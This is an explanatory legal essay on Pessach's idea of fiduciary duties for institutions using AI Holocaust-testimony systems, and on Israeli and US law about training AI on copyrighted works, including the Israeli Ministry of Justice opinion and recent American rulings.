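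Four duties follow. First, the institution must disclose that AI is involved. Pupils facing a screen already know this, but someone watching a video of the lesson may not. Second, it must explain what material the system uses and how the answers relate to it, though it need not publish the code, which would mean little to most visitors. The Shoah Foundation already gives much of this information. Third, it must take reasonable security measures against hacking to protect both the witness and the audience. Fourth, under the duty of integrity, it may choose among many legitimate accounts of the past, but it may not distort its material or knowingly depart from accepted historical truths. A museum that used virtual witnesses to promote Holocaust denial would break this duty.

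Shur-Ofry and Pessach suggest that the idea could also help with older forms of remembrance, such as historic sites and artefacts. IUCC lists two later articles by Pessach on related subjects: a 2021 article in Hebrew on cultural property and collective memory, and a 2022 article with Shur-Ofry, *Intangibles and Collective Memory: The Role (and Rule) of Law*.

### Objections to the fiduciary idea

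Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal because a technology company's duties to its users could conflict with its duties to its shareholders. Shur-Ofry and Pessach reply that the conflict is less acute for memory work, which is long-term and public-spirited. Their reply is convincing for a non-profit museum but much less so for a technology company, and they expect such companies to gain influence over collective memory. They note that Google describes its Cultural Institute as not-for-profit, but Pessach's own criticism of platforms' economic power gives reason to doubt that a public-spirited description is enough to show how a company will behave. YouTube, his leading example of a new memory institution, depends on advertising.

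Enforcement is also difficult. A client can sue a disloyal lawyer over lost money, but a museum visitor who hears a misleading answer has usually lost nothing that a court could easily value. Many users will be anonymous and have no contract. Shur-Ofry and Pessach acknowledge the difficulty and expect courts to develop the doctrine case by case, but they do not explain who could sue or what they would receive if they won. Lawmakers could impose the duties of disclosure and security by ordinary statute and have a regulator enforce them.

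The duty of integrity is the most troublesome because a court would have to decide which historical truths are accepted. Holocaust denial is an easy case, but the 2018 article also mentions a bill the Polish parliament had just approved, which prohibited claims that the Polish nation shared responsibility for Nazi crimes. A government with power over historical truth may use it to protect the nation's reputation. Shur-Ofry and Pessach agree with Balkin that reasonable fiduciary duties are compatible with free speech. But Balkin's duties mainly concern the handling of personal data, while the duty of integrity concerns what an institution may say about history.

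Loyalty to the witness can also conflict with loyalty to the audience. If a survivor misremembers a date, playing the answer unchanged respects the testimony but gives the audience the wrong date. A museum could add a note correcting the date, but the article does not settle which duty comes first.

### From recorded answers to generated ones

*Robotic Collective Memory* predates current generative models. As the article describes it, New Dimensions in Testimony can choose the wrong recording, but it cannot make Gutter say anything he didn't record. Shur-Ofry and Pessach anticipated systems that could invent statements. They imagined an "ultimate witness" to the Vietnam War that would combine many testimonies, compose its own answers and fill gaps with hypotheses, and a virtual Abraham Lincoln that would answer questions using the 40,550 Lincoln papers at the Library of Congress.

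In the memory studies paper *Shall the robots remember?*, Makhortykh (2024) adopts their broad definition of robotic memory and includes search engines, recommender systems and chatbots in it. He adds that these systems exchange information about the past with one another. For example, if someone asks Microsoft's Bing Chat for sources on the Holocaust, its language model sends a request to the Bing search engine. Makhortykh calls these systems "memory gatekeepers", the role Pessach had ascribed to the old physical archives. Accepting this description does not require accepting that the systems' owners should be fiduciaries.

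The concerns about hidden editorial choices, misplaced trust and tampering all apply to generative models, as does the duty to disclose the use of AI. Shur-Ofry and Pessach say an institution should at least reveal that machine learning affects the answers. Explaining how an answer relates to its sources is simple when a system replays a recording, but harder with a generative model, because its developer often cannot trace a sentence to particular documents.

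Integrity also needs some adjustment, because the article is mainly concerned with deliberate distortion, and a generative model can produce a false account of the past that nobody intended. The general duty of care could cover such errors if it required institutions to test a system's accuracy before the public used it.

It is less clear whether the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would be a memory fiduciary. The test depends on what an organization does, so the company might qualify when its chatbot answers questions about history. But the article attributes public trust in museums and archives partly to their public mission, which a chatbot company may not have.

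Gutter consented to take part and gave every answer himself, but a developer could build a generative witness from existing letters and testimonies without asking the people who left them. Shur-Ofry and Pessach recognised that using archives this way could raise questions of copyright, privacy and publicity rights, which they left for future research.

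## What is on record from him about training AI on copyrighted works?

Pessach has no known article, interview or public submission on training AI on copyrighted works. *Robotic Collective Memory* comes closest, with a brief remark on copyright in AI systems built from archives. Training involves copyright because developers usually copy works to build the large collections of data used to train a model.

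The lack of a known statement is weak evidence that he has never made one. The selected publications on his Hebrew-language profile at the Hebrew University end in 2017, and his latest known article dates from 2022, before most of the lawsuits over generative AI. He could have signed a law professors' brief in an American case or answered a government consultation without listing it anywhere. Unless such a text turns up, nobody can fairly call him a supporter or an opponent of free training. His earlier work supports only inferences about his position, and those depend on what the law now allows.

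### The Ministry of Justice opinion

The main Israeli guidance is an opinion from the Ministry of Justice. *Israel*, a guide to the country's AI law (Steinman, Brook and colleagues, 2024), dates it to 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Ministry concluded that, with some exceptions, developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Its aim was partly economic, and the American copyright lawyer Jonathan Band quotes its hope that removing legal uncertainty would make Israeli companies more competitive.

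The Ministry relied mainly on fair use. Israel's fair use section lists purposes, so the Ministry fit training into the list by treating the creation of a training database as study and research. It also called the use "transformative", an American term for a use that gives a work a new purpose or character. *Innovation and Regulation* (2023), a summary by the law firm Gornitzky, reports that the Ministry also made a practical argument about what it would cost a developer to license every work.

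The Ministry drew on American decisions, including the Google Books case, for its point about transformation. That comparison is limited because Google's scans helped people find books, whereas a generative model can write something that a customer uses instead of a book. The Ministry's opinion also predates *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court gave less weight to a new meaning or message where the user and the copyright owner were selling to the same market for the same purpose.

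The second ground was the exemption for incidental use, which typically covers things like a painting visible in the background of a film scene. It might help a developer who trains on street photographs that happen to show a mural, but it would hardly help one who deliberately copies novels.

The third was the exemption for transient copies, meaning temporary copies made as part of a technical process. The Ministry thought this could apply where a developer deletes the works once training ends, but accepted that this was not the standard case. The statute also requires that the temporary copy have no significant economic value of its own, and a carefully assembled training set may well have such value.

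The Ministry made an exception for a dataset that consists only of one author's works and is used to compete with her in her existing markets. Peled (2023), in *Can Copyrighted Content be Used for Machine Learning?*, explains that the developer needs permission in that case. Some summaries describe the exception more broadly. For example, law.co.il's *Israeli Ministry of Justice Opinion on Fair Use of Copyrighted Content* (2022) extends it to the works of a few creators. The wording matters for the kind of project that Pessach has studied. A museum that trained a model on one ghetto diarist's papers would be using a single author's work but not competing with her, so the exception as Band quotes it would not apply.

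Herzog's *Ministry of Justice Opinion on the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2023) points out that the opinion covers only the learning process, not the model's output. A developer could therefore train a model lawfully and still face a claim if the model reproduced a long passage from a novel.

The opinion does not bind the courts either. Band writes that Israeli copyright experts expect judges to give it significant weight, but Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports no Israeli copyright decisions or pending cases about AI.

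### Israel since the opinion

Israel has no known statute on AI training. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright: Issues and Solutions*, the Israeli lawyers Yoram Lichtenstein and Asaf Cohen Zidon apply the theories that justify intellectual property, much as Pessach did in *Mishpatim*. They conclude that existing legislation does not give a proper answer if courts apply it directly, and they propose alternatives. In June 2026 the news site Walla described growing demand in Israel for regulation and transparency about AI in creative work.

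In January 2025 the Ministry also asked for comments on the barriers that copyright creates for libraries, archives and museums in the digital age. The request was not about AI training, but the reply from the Library Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents American library associations, addresses whether a contract can take away a use that the statute permits, a question that also affects AI developers.

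According to the Alliance, the Ministry holds that a standard-form contract cannot do this but a negotiated one can. The Alliance wants Israel to protect libraries, archives and museums against both kinds of contract. If training is fair use and the Ministry is right, a website's standard terms presumably could not forbid it, but a publisher could still forbid it in a negotiated database licence. Steinman and colleagues describe two district court cases in which judges declined to enforce a website's ban on scraping, the automated collection of its content. These cases are weak authority for copying novels or songs, because both concerned advertisements on online bulletin boards, and in one of them the judge doubted that the largely factual material had any copyright protection.

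### How American judges have divided

American rulings matter in Israel because, as the law firm Barnea Lande notes, Israeli law has adopted the same four fair use factors. Those rulings conflict. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense for using headnotes from Westlaw, a legal database, to develop a competing research tool. The tool was not generative AI, and its direct competition with Westlaw weighed heavily against fair use.

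In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors whose books Anthropic had copied. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he found that training a language model on books could be transformative fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought unlicensed training would often be unlawful because a model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that reasoning, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

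In a non-binding report that May, the US Copyright Office had predicted that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. S. Horowitz's *Copyrighted Works and Training AI Models* describes the report for Israeli readers. The question was still unsettled in November 2026, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026). The TRAIN Act, one of the bills before Congress, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their works, but it would not decide whether the developer had to pay.

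### Where his earlier arguments point

Pessach's arguments concern search engines, video sites and file-sharing, so applying them to AI training is inference. The most direct connection is the Google Books case. In *Beyond IP*, Pessach counted that ruling among those that helped the platforms, whereas the Israeli Ministry used it to support free training. Anyone who accepts his criticism has reason to worry that the Ministry's approach would give AI companies a similar advantage.

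His concern for creators' income suggests the same conclusion. He thought YouTube paid rights owners too little, and a developer that relies on fair use need not pay them anything. A model that produces cheap substitutes for articles or illustrations could also put the same pressure on paid work that he attributed to free content.

Even so, the comparison with YouTube is imperfect. AI developers rely more on subscriptions and fees than on advertising, and a model usually does not display the works it learned from. So Pessach's account of how audiences gather on one platform applies less to AI than his account of free inputs does.

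His argument about bargaining power also supports requiring permission for training, because publishers with large catalogues could then negotiate with developers. One agreement with such a publisher could cover thousands of works, which would weaken the Ministry's argument about licensing costs. Pessach's objection to compulsory licences would apply to a scheme that let developers train on everything for a set fee.

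Other parts of his work support an exemption. He recommended robust fair use in 2013, and in *Beyond IP* he accepted that critics "rightly" stress the social costs of proprietary rights. His 2003 article gives a more specific reason for caution about licensing. Studios and labels with large catalogues could favour their own AI products, or license only to developers that suited them. Large developers could pay for access more easily than new ones, so a licensing rule might strengthen both large rights holders and large developers. His concern about concentrated power does not by itself show which rule would be better.

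The *Mishpatim* article does not settle the question either. In it, Pessach tentatively suggested exempting uses that do not harm an author's legitimate expectation of profit. Few novelists writing in 2010 expected to sell training rights. Authors today may well expect to, now that some publishers have sold such licences, but the legitimacy of that expectation depends partly on whether the law requires a licence. Chhabria faced the same problem in *Kadrey* and refused to count lost training fees as market harm, because otherwise the owner would win every time.

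His 2008 proposal for reciprocal exemptions is a less familiar option. If the law applied it to AI training, a company that relied on an exemption to copy other people's works could not use its contract terms to deny others a comparable use of its own material. AI companies commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model. The condition would help competitors and address Pessach's concern about power, but it would not address his concern about income, because authors would still receive nothing.

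One could also apply to AI training the distinction he drew for the safe harbour, which he wanted to keep mainly for individuals and non-commercial services. Universities, archives and museums could then use works freely, while large companies would pay. His fair use proposals for Holocaust materials fit well with free use by such institutions. But the distinction is harder to maintain for AI than for a video site, because a university can train a model without paying for the works and publish it, and a company can then build a paid product on it without having copied any of the works itself.
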